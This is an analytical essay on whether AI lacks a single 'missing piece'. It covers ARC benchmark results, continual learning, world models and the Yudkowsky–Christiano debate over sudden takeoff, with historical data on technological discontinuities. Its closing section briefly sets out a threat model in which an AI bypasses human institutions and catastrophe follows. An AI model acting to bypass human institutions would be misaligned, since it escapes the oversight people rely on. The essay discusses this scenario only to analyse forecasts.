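The same work often improves several components, so they tend to be good or bad together. The Wrights' wind tunnel, for example, gave them better wings and better propellers. If four parts each have an 80% chance of being good enough, this correlation raises the chance of success from 41% towards 80%. Parts can also be negatively correlated, either because they compete for weight or money or because improving one makes another worse, as a larger lens reduces the depth of focus. If no two parts ever fall short together, their 20% chances of failure add up to 80%, and the chance of success drops to 20%.

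When other components improve at the same time, the named one looks more decisive than it was. Suppose that while the engineer works on her part, other people have an even chance of fixing each of the other shortfalls. The chance that the device works when she finishes rises from 41% to 66%, but in almost two-fifths of those successes, her part would not have been enough without the other fixes. Problems that engineers considered solved can also return as a system advances, as Rough Type points out. The lathe frames of 1900, for example, had been adequate for the old steel but not for the new.

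Substitution also raises the chance of success, but it makes the original diagnosis less important. If strength elsewhere can make up for any one shortfall, the device works 82% of the time once the engineer has supplied her component. But it would have worked 41% of the time without her component, because the same strength could have made up for its absence. So half of the successes didn't need it. Chipmakers similarly did without X-rays, and neural network researchers without layer-by-layer pretraining.

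## Which missing ingredients have been named for today's AI systems, and how have they fared?

François Chollet, a French AI researcher, is one of the few people who have said what AI lacks and also supplied a test that would show when AI has it. In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce that skill with enough training data. He proposed instead to judge a system by how efficiently it picks up skills that nobody prepared it for. With the paper he published a set of puzzles to measure this, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC.

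Each ARC task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. In one public task, the rule is to colour the area inside each green loop yellow, which most people see at once. Every task has its own rule, and Chollet kept some tasks private, so a program can't get far by memorizing answers.

In June 2024 Chollet told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models store a huge number of patterns and retrieve one that fits, but can't put together a new one when nothing fits. He proposed program search, in which a computer tries combinations of simple operations until one reproduces all the examples, and a neural network suggests which combinations to try. For the green loops, a program might find the empty cells, discard those connected to the edge of the grid, and colour the rest yellow.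 With a library of 100 operations there are $100^5$, or 10 billion, programs of five steps. If the network can narrow the choice to five operations at each step, only $5^5 = 3{,}125$ remain.

This is an unusually good diagnosis to check because it has a date and states the gap separately from the remedy. Chollet also told Patel he would like to see a language-type model score about 80% on ARC after training only on basic knowledge.

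### What happened to the ARC scores

OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, scored about 5%. Days after the interview, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write roughly 8,000 short programs for each puzzle and kept the ones that reproduced the examples. He got 50% on a public set of tasks, using a method close to Chollet's own.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI had trained it by *reinforcement learning*, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that o3 scored 75.7% with 6 attempts at each task and 87.5% with 1,024. It also said OpenAI had trained o3 on three-quarters of the public training tasks, so the model didn't meet Chollet's condition about basic knowledge.

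The foundation has since released two harder versions. ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids, while ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, where the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error.

| Version | Best AI score at or near launch | Later scores |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 98% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Single figures | 84.6% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) |
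| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 30.2% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026); 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

GPT-6 Astra has a second ARC-AGI-3 score, 99.9%, from a test with a different harness, the software that shows the model the game and passes its moves back. The foundation got 62.7% with its Standard harness, which treats all developers' models alike, and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's context. Only the 62.7% is a fair comparison with other companies' models. Both scores are from the same day, so the gap between them isn't progress over time.

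### Did reasoning models supply Chollet's ingredient?

When OpenAI announced o3, Chollet accepted that it could adapt to tasks it had never encountered, which earlier GPT models could not do. He guessed that it was searching through possible chains of reasoning, which he considered program search carried out in ordinary language.

He was right about the gap. Models that answered immediately did badly on ARC, and the record scores have come from models that work on each task at length first. It is less clear whether he was right about the remedy. OpenAI staff had described o1, the model before o3, as just a language model trained by reinforcement learning, and the company didn't publish enough about o3 for outsiders to tell whether it contained a separate search. Making 1,024 attempts is a kind of search. But in June 2024 "program" meant something a computer could run and check against the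 examples, and a page of reasoning isn't a program in that sense. Counting any successful method of working something out as program search would make his claim about the remedy almost impossible to disprove.

Greenblatt's experiment suggests that the remedy as literally proposed would have partly closed the gap. Reasoning training then closed most of it without that remedy, so the gap seems to have been correctly named, but people largely bypassed the proposed remedy. A model that did equally well on unseen tasks while answering immediately would have refuted the diagnosis itself.

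Chollet's defenders can point out that scores fell to nearly zero with each new version of ARC, although people solved the tasks without preparation. That suggests models adapt best to tasks like those their developers trained them on. On this view, the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores may reflect practice on similar games, while others would attribute it to a general improvement in adapting, and the scores alone can't settle which is right. If a model scored high on the first day of a new version, on a kind of task no developer had anticipated, that would be strong evidence against Chollet's remaining claim.

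### A worker who never gets better

Chan (2025), in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, observes that researchers often name *continual learning* as a major missing component. This is lasting improvement from experience after deployment, without the loss of earlier knowledge. Even a model that masters a new game in an hour will normally have to relearn it the next day. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, as finding the phrase odd because he considers all learning continual.

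A language model's knowledge is in its *weights*, the numbers that set how strongly each unit in the network influences others. Training adjusts the weights, but the developer freezes them when it releases the model, so nothing a user tells the model changes them. Within one conversation, the model can still use whatever is in its *context window*, the text it can take into account at once. Products that seem to remember their users store notes in a separate database and copy the relevant ones into the window. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares this to the man in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

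In a June blog post, Patel (2025) made the best-known case that learning on the job matters. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy up transcripts, choose clips and help write essays for his podcast. He rated them 5 out of 10 at these jobs, and they didn't improve with use, whereas his human editors did because they noticed small things and adjusted.

Patel's main illustration is a saxophone lesson. A child learns by blowing, listening and trying again. If each student instead got only one attempt, and the teacher passed notes on what went wrong to the next beginner, nobody would learn to play, however good the notes became. Patel thinks users are stuck teaching language models this way. The models did improve within a session, and they began to suggest good paragraphs after he had rewritten several bad ones, but they lost these improvements by the next session.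 Summaries helped less than he hoped. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, would sometimes undo an improvement he had worked out with it because its summary of the session had left out the reason for the change.

Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped there, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. For instance, after six months an AI video editor would know his tastes and his audience as well as a human editor would.

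We can test two of Patel's claims separately. He would be wrong that AI systems need to learn on the job if they replaced a large share of office workers without getting better at the work. His claim that notes can't substitute for that learning would fail if a model with frozen weights and a good filing system improved as much over six months as his editors do.

Greenblatt, replying to the post, doubted that learning was the bottleneck for most useful work. In mid-2025 AI systems still fell short of what a human programmer could do in three hours, and he thought this was mostly because they got confused or were bad at acting on their own. He thought some extra training on examples would probably be enough for Patel's podcast jobs. Programming gives his view some support, since in January 2026 Transformer described language models as having taken over software engineering, with their weights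 still frozen. But Patel had already set programming apart as a field where nearly everything that matters gets written down, and his argument is stronger for jobs where much of it isn't.

### Why not just keep training the model?

A developer could in principle update a model's weights every night with whatever users had taught it that day, but malicious users could teach it terrible things. Another difficulty is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on something new ruins what the network could do before. Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2026), in *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*, note that researchers have many techniques for reducing it but little theory of when and why those techniques fail.

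A toy network with two weights shows the problem. It gives the answer

$$y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2.$$

Suppose we train the network to answer 2 when the inputs are $(1, 0)$, which leaves it with $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 0$. Then we train it to answer 5 when the inputs are $(1, 1)$. Its first answer is 2, which is 3 too low, and ordinary training raises both weights equally until they reach 3.5 and 1.5. The network now gets the new question right, but it answers 3.5 to the old one instead of 2.

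Weights of 2 and 3 would have answered both questions. Training would have found them if we had kept practising the old question alongside the new one, a method called *replay*. If the new question had used the inputs $(0, 1)$, training would have changed only $w_2$ and done no harm. Forgetting therefore depends on how much two tasks change the same weights. In a network with $n$ weights, two randomly chosen directions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.7 for two weights and 0.01 for ten thousand. Real tasks don't change the weights in random directions, but this calculation suggests why a big network might forget less than a small one.

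Developers can also leave the original weights alone and train a small addition. *Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, replaces a grid of weights $W$ with

$$W + BA,$$

where $B$ is a tall, thin grid and $A$ a short, wide one, and only $A$ and $B$ change. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With $B$ eight columns wide and $A$ eight rows high, the addition contains 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Removing it restores the original model exactly. Transformer likens LoRA to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which works for adjusting recipes but won't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

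Researchers at Google have tried changing the design of the model. Their Titans system, described in December 2024, adds a small memory network that updates its own weights when it receives surprising input, while the main model stays frozen. In Nested Learning, published in November 2025, some layers change quickly and others slowly, so that new information doesn't immediately overwrite the old. A model built this way beat standard designs on several tests, but it had at most 1.3 billion weights, far fewer than commercial models. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the model probably just forgets a little less. To learn as people do, a system would have to gather its own training data and work out what problem it was facing, and nobody had tested the new model on that.

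### Did researchers work on the wrong problem?

Lampinen (2026), in *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, argues that researchers concentrated on what turned out to be the wrong problems. For decades they mostly studied forgetting, by training small networks, some only a few layers deep, on many tasks in a row.

He offers several reasons to think forgetting is less fundamental than it looked. Knowledge that seems lost is often still present in a network's inner layers, and retraining just the output layers can recover it. Larger networks forget less, and so do networks that have already trained on a lot of related material. The companies train today's models in stages on very different kinds of data, which wouldn't work if each stage wiped out the one before. He makes a similar argument about *loss of plasticity*, where early learning makes a network worse at later learning.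 Common techniques such as keeping weights small reduce that too.

Lampinen considers learning that builds on itself the harder problem. A mathematician who has mastered hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and it may deepen her grasp of the earlier ones. Language models have trained on an enormous number of tasks, yet they can't reliably learn a new field as efficiently as that training should allow. They often pick up a new task well from examples in the context window, but there is no general method for carrying that knowledge into later work.

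His strongest argument is the one from training stages, but it proves less than it might seem to. Developers plan those stages, mix old material with new, and penalize the model for drifting too far. They have shown that experts can control forgetting, but not that a model can learn safely from whatever it encounters each day. Transformer's article also cites some evidence that larger language models forget more, which contradicts him on scale. Researchers could help settle the question by training a large model on a hundred tasks in the order they arise in some real job, without going back over old data. If performance on the first task collapsed, Lampinen would be wrong about forgetting. If the model still did the first task well but took as long to learn the hundredth as it had the first, he would be right about what remains to be solved.

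Some of the methods Lampinen lists already go beyond taking notes. In *context distillation*, a developer records what a model predicts with certain instructions or documents in its window, then trains it to make the same predictions without them. This moves the knowledge from the window into the weights. But a developer can't do this for every conversation, and no window holds unlimited notes. Lampinen thinks combining these methods may be enough, with cost as the main obstacle. He says designers may also have to remove the sharp boundary between learning in the window and learning in the weights, which animals don't have.

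*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an online essay, considers whether frozen models with good notes might be enough for any practical purpose, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. The comparison shows that substitutes can work, but not whether notes can replace continual learning.

### Is it the last gap?

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the range and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It splits this into ten abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence, each worth 10% of the total score. One is long-term memory storage, tested with requests such as recalling the gist of yesterday's conversation. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% overall and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, but both scored zero for memory storage. The paper calls this perhaps the most significant bottleneck,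 and describes long context windows and document search as workarounds that hide the problem.

The paper's own scores are evidence against calling memory storage the last gap. GPT-5 scored 57%, and full marks for memory storage would have added 10 points, raising it to 67%. It would still have fallen short on speed, vision, working memory and several other abilities.

The paper adds up the scores, which treats the abilities as substitutes. Yet it also compares a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, which would make the abilities complements. If they were perfect complements, GPT-5's total would be zero. That can't be right either, since people with severe amnesia can still reason and talk. How much memory is worth depends on the job, and the score doesn't measure that. To show that memory isn't the main bottleneck, someone would have to give a model good memory and find that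 it did most jobs no better.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, is often cited as agreeing with Patel. He did tell Patel that continual learning was "an important and correct thing" to advocate. He said that a human isn't an AGI, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on learning as they go. He wants to build a superintelligence that resembles a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little and is sent out to become a doctor or a programmer.

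But he said the most fundamental problem is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, without anyone designing a scoring system for her. He said evolution might explain people's advantage in seeing and moving, but they also learn mathematics and programming well, and neither existed for most of human history. So he suspects that people have a better method of learning. He has ideas about what that method is but wouldn't discuss them.

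If Sutskever's diagnosis is right, a model that updated its weights every night would still need far too many examples to learn an editor's job from one editor. Greenblatt makes a related point in his reply to Patel, saying that models are worse than people at judging whether their own work went well and at learning a lot from each attempt. He sees both as matters of degree that are already improving. Sutskever's diagnosis would be wrong if nightly updates made today's models good employees even though they still needed as many examples. Since Sutskever keeps his remedy secret, nobody can yet say whether it works.

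Patel has become more cautious about naming the last missing piece. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he writes that people keep solving the bottlenecks they thought stood between them and AGI, such as general understanding and reasoning, and still don't have it. He says that in 2020 he would have been certain that a model as good as Google's Gemini 3 could automate half of knowledge work. By 2030 he expects significant progress on continual learning, but also expects to be saying that AI needs several more things. That is honest, but his diagnosis is hard to refute if he can always add another missing part. He does offer a fixed standard, the automation of 95% of knowledge work.

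### Amodei's reply and Douglas's date

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks the gap is both less important and easier to fill. In a July 2025 interview (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2025), he asked listeners to imagine a Nobel prizewinner in biology who can't take in new information, and argued that ten million such people would still make a lot of discoveries.

He also argued that longer context windows fill much of the gap. A person hears roughly 100 million words in a lifetime, and he saw no reason in principle why a model couldn't have a window that long. But in the standard design, a model compares each new word with every earlier one, so without shortcuts, reading through a window 100 times longer takes 10,000 times as many comparisons. Hendrycks and colleagues add that very long contexts can overload a model's attention, and doubt that the approach will extend to weeks of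 accumulated work.

Amodei's third argument comes from precedent. He said that reasoning had looked like a fundamental obstacle two years earlier, but was solved by reinforcement learning and letting the model write things down. He added that Anthropic already had "maybe some evidence" that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". The ARC results support his claim about reasoning, but choosing a problem that was still unsolved would have supported the opposite conclusion. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* sorts the remaining gaps by whether they need routine engineering, a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models, or a shift as large as the pretrained transformer. By Amodei's comparison, continual learning would need at most the second.

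In early 2026 he told Patel that it is a real puzzle why models need trillions of words when people don't, but that it probably doesn't matter. In *We are near the end of the exponential*, he says he thinks of a model's training as something between evolution and a person's learning, and of its learning within the context window as something between long-term and short-term learning. He would be wrong about the difficulty if several more years of larger models and longer windows left AI workers no better in their sixth month than in their first, and wrong about the importance if vast numbers of expert but forgetful models produced few discoveries.

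His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted on the podcast No Priors that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way in 2026", according to gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026). Both men work for a company that has bet on scaling up existing methods, and Sutskever runs one that has bet on new ideas, so each side has a commercial reason for its diagnosis. Both sides also know more than outsiders about what their laboratories have tried.

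With less than three months of 2026 left, the public evidence doesn't support Douglas. In late May, Lampinen was still asking whether something fundamental was missing. Young (2026) reports in *What AI Still Doesn't Know* that Richard Zemel, an AI researcher who lectured at Columbia in March, argued that the most advanced systems had made only a small start on learning over time. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues write in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* that memory features are already widely used, while changing the weights after release is still being researched.

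Their paper also shows how the prediction could end in a dispute. They count learning within the context window and stored notes as forms of continual learning. By that standard, some continual learning existed before Douglas spoke, and a developer with a better note-taking system could claim success by December. If "solved" means that a model's weights safely absorb what it learns at work, success this year looks unlikely, although a laboratory might have a method it hasn't released. Chan's talk suggests one reason it might withhold such a method: many existing ways of testing and aligning AI systems assume a model that doesn't change.

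The definition used here doesn't mention weights, and it seems fairer to judge a system by whether it does the job better after months of experience while keeping its old abilities. Few people are measuring that. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), a speaker named Asawa argued that the field isn't really evaluating continual learning. Existing tests often check whether a system remembers a fact, not whether it works better because of it. Stringing together ordinary exam questions doesn't help, because the sequence needs to contain something worth learning. Models have also trained on so much of the internet that it's hard to find a task that is new to them. A convincing test would put a model and a new human employee in a workplace unfamiliar to both for several months and compare how much each improved. If a model kept pace with the human by the end of December, Douglas would be right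 whether or not its weights had changed.

### LeCun and the world model

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks the missing piece is a *world model*, an internal model that predicts how a situation will change and how an action will affect it. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed training systems largely on video, having them predict the important features of what comes next instead of every pixel, and using those predictions to plan. He argues that text leaves out most of what a small child learns by watching and touching things. As an example, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman in January 2022 that no text explains that an object resting on a table moves when you push the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Language models were answering such questions correctly within about a year, for the same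 reason that they picked up the common sense Lenat wanted to write down by hand. LeCun's broader diagnosis has held up better, because describing what happens to a plate on a table is much easier than clearing the table. He would be wrong if a robot controlled by a system trained mainly on text, with no separate training in predicting physical events, could tidy unfamiliar kitchens as reliably as a person. His remedy would fail if systems built to his design, given ample data and computing power, did no better at such chores than competing systems.

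## Does a record of wrong diagnoses make a sudden jump in AI less likely?

Experts could often misname the missing piece even if one exists, so their mistakes don't show that AI will improve smoothly. The best-known case for a jump doesn't depend on anyone naming the piece correctly. In September 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote out his objections as he read an essay by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects more gradual change. MIRI (2021), the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, published them that November, along with a conversation between the two men.

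### Nineteen insights out of twenty

Yudkowsky's main evidence in the transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021) is the difference between people and chimpanzees. He supposed that general intelligence requires a handful of parts, including perception, a store of concepts, memory for events and memory for skills. Chimpanzees have all of these, and he suggested that adding some ability to reflect would produce a human.

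Evolution adds only a few genes at a time, so he thinks the change to the brain must have been fairly small. Yet a brain that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting other people could also build a nuclear power station. He infers that a small change to a working design can bring a huge range of abilities at once. An AI developer who found such a change could then make the system 100 times larger by adding processors.

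He accepted that every breakthrough has precursors, but denied that a system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights has 95% of the final ability, or even 10% of the effect on the world. As an example, he suggested that no cryptocurrency released a year before Bitcoin had all but one of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

He also compared AI to a nuclear pile, in which a neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons. If each neutron leads on average to $k$ new ones, and $k$ is below 1, a single neutron starts a chain with an average total of

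$$1 + k + k^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}.$$

The total is 100 neutrons when $k$ is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. At 1.001 the total has no limit, and after 10,000 generations one neutron has on average become about 22,000. A change of 0.2% in $k$ therefore turns a reaction that dies out into one that runs away. How sudden this looks depends on what people measure. The total climbs steeply as $k$ approaches 1, so a physicist counting neutrons can see the threshold coming, but someone watching for useful power would notice almost nothing until afterwards.

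### Crude versions first

Christiano argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that a slightly worse version of something is easier to develop, so somebody will build it first, and that a slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would already transform the world. He predicted that world output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even this gradual scenario requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% now.

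He also thought that past AI applications had depended relatively little on key insights. If a system's value comes from hundreds of small improvements, a version that lacks one of them is nearly as good.

He replied to the chimpanzee comparison that evolution wasn't selecting for usefulness, and that a trait can change very quickly when it isn't being optimized. AI developers do optimize for usefulness, so they should develop the valuable abilities as early as they can. AI Impacts adds that people may owe much of their success to language and shared inventions, and less to vastly better individual brains.

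These replies weaken the comparison but don't refute it. Yudkowsky answered that, whatever evolution was selecting for, a small change did produce general intelligence, so such changes exist and a developer could find one. But this is a single case, and nobody has established what the change was. In a passage quoted in *Missing gear for intelligence*, he granted that evolution can't add a missing gear, because every ancestor had to work without it. He also allowed that our ancestors may just have become more curious, in which case he wouldn't expect the same jump in AI. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticizes Christiano's reply on chimpanzees but reports only a small shift towards expecting very fast progress.

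### How often has technology jumped?

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) measured discontinuities in past technologies. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. If a new device reaches 800 five years later, that is 100 years of progress at the old rate in five years, which AI Impacts counts as a 95-year discontinuity.

The researchers examined 38 trends in 21 areas, such as ship size, explosives and computer chess. They also judged whether each jump was clear, meaning well outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend.

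| Size of jump | Jumps found | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years or more | 88 | 20 of 38 |
| 10 years or more, and clear | 20 | 16 of 38 |
| 100 years or more | 39 | 15 of 38 |
| 100 years or more, and clear | 14 | 12 of 38 |

Ten events produced the 14 largest clear jumps. One was the first nuclear weapon, which was about 4,500 times as powerful as its weight in TNT. Over the previous thousand years or so, explosives had improved from about half as strong as TNT to twice as strong.

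The researchers chose trends they thought might contain jumps, so 12 out of 38 is at best a loose upper limit for technology in general. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) puts the average rate of large, clear jumps at 0.1% per trend per year, or about 2% over 20 years. The choice of trends makes this figure too high, but it may be too low for a modern technology, because some of the trends go back thousands of years and most of the jumps came after 1800. Grace concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not that common. An AI Impacts page about AGI, last updated a month later, still called the base rate "extremely low" but treated the question as open.

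In the study's two AI trends, neither chess programs nor AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, showed a jump of ten years or more. AlexNet is weak evidence, though, because the researchers had only two years of earlier results to compare it with.

The study also leaves out the first time anyone achieves something, since any progress from zero would count as an infinite jump. For example, its airspeed records begin in 1903, so the Wrights' first flight doesn't count as a jump. This is a serious gap, because people who expect a last missing piece often have a first success like this in mind.

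AI Impacts replies that an important first should also cause a jump in some broader measure that people already track. Flight fits this fairly well. The Wrights' machine could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909, so even if it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only six years ahead of ships. Aeroplanes kept getting faster, but they couldn't affect the Atlantic crossing record until they had the range. In 1919 one crossed without stopping, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Range was the last missing piece for this purpose, and engineers had increased it gradually.

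### Progress is smoother when people know what to fix

AI Impacts has an economic argument against jumps in value for money. If guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets exceeded 500 metres a second, makers would be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. The new gun would be far better but also far more expensive, so buyers would see no great jump in value for money. Nuclear weapons are some evidence for this, since they were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same effect.

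*Missing gear for intelligence* asks whether this argument assumes that people can locate the threshold in advance. It seems to, and the record of misnamed bottlenecks suggests they often can't. Chipmakers, for example, spent heavily on X-ray lithography because experts expected optical lithography to reach its limit. When money goes to the wrong component, nobody has bid up the cost of the right one, and whoever finds it may get a huge improvement for little money. Wrong diagnoses therefore make abrupt gains somewhat more likely than they would be if everyone knew what to fix. The effect is smaller when many groups are trying different approaches.

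Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, show how this can happen. Physicists took a theory from 1957 to rule them out above about 30 kelvin, or −243°C. In 1986 researchers found that a ceramic, an unexpected kind of material, was a superconductor at around that temperature. The following year a related ceramic worked at over 90 kelvin, a jump that AI Impacts counts as 140 years of progress at the earlier rate.

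But a jump can come from a direction people expect. In 1919, several teams were competing for a large prize that a newspaper had offered for flying the Atlantic. Grace also thinks that anyone who followed the trend in rocket speeds could have predicted the jump that intercontinental missiles brought in 1957.

### How much does a failed diagnosis count against a last piece?

Suppose we think it equally likely that AI has one gap left or several. Somebody supplies the component that experts called the last one, and no jump follows. If there was only one gap, the experts must have named the wrong one. If there were several, no jump was possible yet. With $p$ as the experts' chance of naming a single remaining gap correctly, the probability that there is only one gap becomes

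$$\frac{1-p}{2-p}.$$

| Experts' chance of naming a single gap correctly | After one failed diagnosis | After three |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 38% | 18% |
| 10% | 47% | 42% |

The starting odds are invented, and the last column treats the three diagnoses as independent, which overstates the evidence when experts share assumptions. But the comparison between the rows doesn't depend on the exact numbers. The worse experts are at identifying the last missing piece, the less we can learn from their failures about whether one exists.

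The record is much stronger evidence against forecasts of the form "solve X and the jump follows". Such a forecast is right only if X is a real gap and everything else is ready. Even if each of the other parts is probably ready, at least one may well not be, as the example of a device with five components showed.

### Would continual learning set off a jump?

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that the last missing piece may be close. An *overhang* is capability that people can't fully use until there is a further advance. A language model already has two large memories. Its weights hold more facts than anyone could learn in several lifetimes, and an ordinary context window can hold a 300-page book. But nothing passes from the window into the weights. If a developer connected the two, the model would already have most of what it needed to use the connection.

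The essay cites early results from the Google designs that update some of their own weights. In one experiment, researchers added layers that update at different speeds to an existing model with 8 billion weights, then had it learn two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A standard model, learning only within its context window, lost much of the first language when it went on to the second. The version with three update speeds did nearly as well as a model that had learned only one language. Another model needed extra training, but then combined scattered facts with over 90% accuracy in texts roughly 40 to 80 times as long as those on which GPT-4 failed.

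The essay argues that the path to AGI may be shorter than people expect if these techniques scale up and no other major obstacle appears. The experiments give some evidence that the techniques will scale, but none that other obstacles won't appear. One such obstacle might be that models still need far too many examples, as Sutskever argues.

The jump may also be smaller because a better method would replace stored notes and summaries, which already do part of the job. AI Impacts makes a similar point about a new audio player, which can spread to millions of computers overnight but mostly replaces players that were slightly worse. The essay suggests that notes are a poorer substitute than the older players were, because a model reading its notes probably only recombines ideas it already has, while changing the weights might let it form new ones. If so, the gain from connecting the memories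 could be large.

### Can we relax until it arrives?

People also reassure themselves by pointing to missing pieces. They argue, for example, that AI systems that can't learn on the job can't change very much yet. This argument holds only if continual learning is necessary and has no good substitute.

Confident claims about what machines couldn't do have also been wrong. Lenat thought machines couldn't learn to read without hand-written knowledge, and Bar-Hillel thought no imaginable program could choose the right meaning of "pen" in "The box was in the pen". Someone who relied on either claim would have been unprepared for language models.

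Other claims about what a technology needed have held up well. Nobody flew with the engines of 1886, and nobody has built anything like a modern language model on a PDP-10. In these examples, people were right that a technology needed much more of some broad input, such as power or calculation, and wrong that it needed a particular method. That suggests it's safer to say that AI won't replace most office workers until it gets better with experience than to say it won't do so until its weights change after release.

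Even the safer claim covers only jobs that depend on accumulated experience. An AI system could have drastic effects in fields where it already has enough knowledge. And if the overhang argument is right, a single new model could remove the reassurance the claim offers.

### An ability can jump before its effects do

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree partly about how quickly AI abilities turn into effects. Yudkowsky doesn't expect most abilities to have large effects as soon as they appear. He argues that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little, because bureaucracy causes most of the delay. He expects world output to stay on its usual trend until an AI can bypass human institutions, and then expects catastrophe within moments. Christiano expects the economy to speed up years earlier.

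Past jumps often had little immediate effect. Grace found them especially common in features that weren't a product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends of this kind had 4.6 jumps each on average, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it ran at a loss for years. The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic was a breakthrough for short messages, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

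Continual learning could also start slowly because it would be expensive to give each user a separately updated model. AI companies keep costs down by using the same weights to serve many people at once. With 8 billion weights per model and two bytes per weight, a million users would need 16 million gigabytes of storage, and the company would lose much of the saving from serving them together. The overhang essay therefore predicts that companies will begin with updates that they calculate in advance and share among many users. Large firms might later pay for models that keep learning from their own documents and code.

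AI laboratories could avoid much of this delay by using a new model themselves before selling it. Yudkowsky expects the decisive system to be a research prototype, well ahead of anything on the market. If a model that learns on the job also speeds up AI research, it could help build its successor before it visibly affects the economy. AI Impacts doubts that this feedback loop would come to dominate, since feedback loops are common and very rarely go far or fast enough to do so. It says it could change its mind if quantitative models predicted very fast growth. The early signs would appear in the laboratories' own rate of progress, which outsiders can't easily measure.
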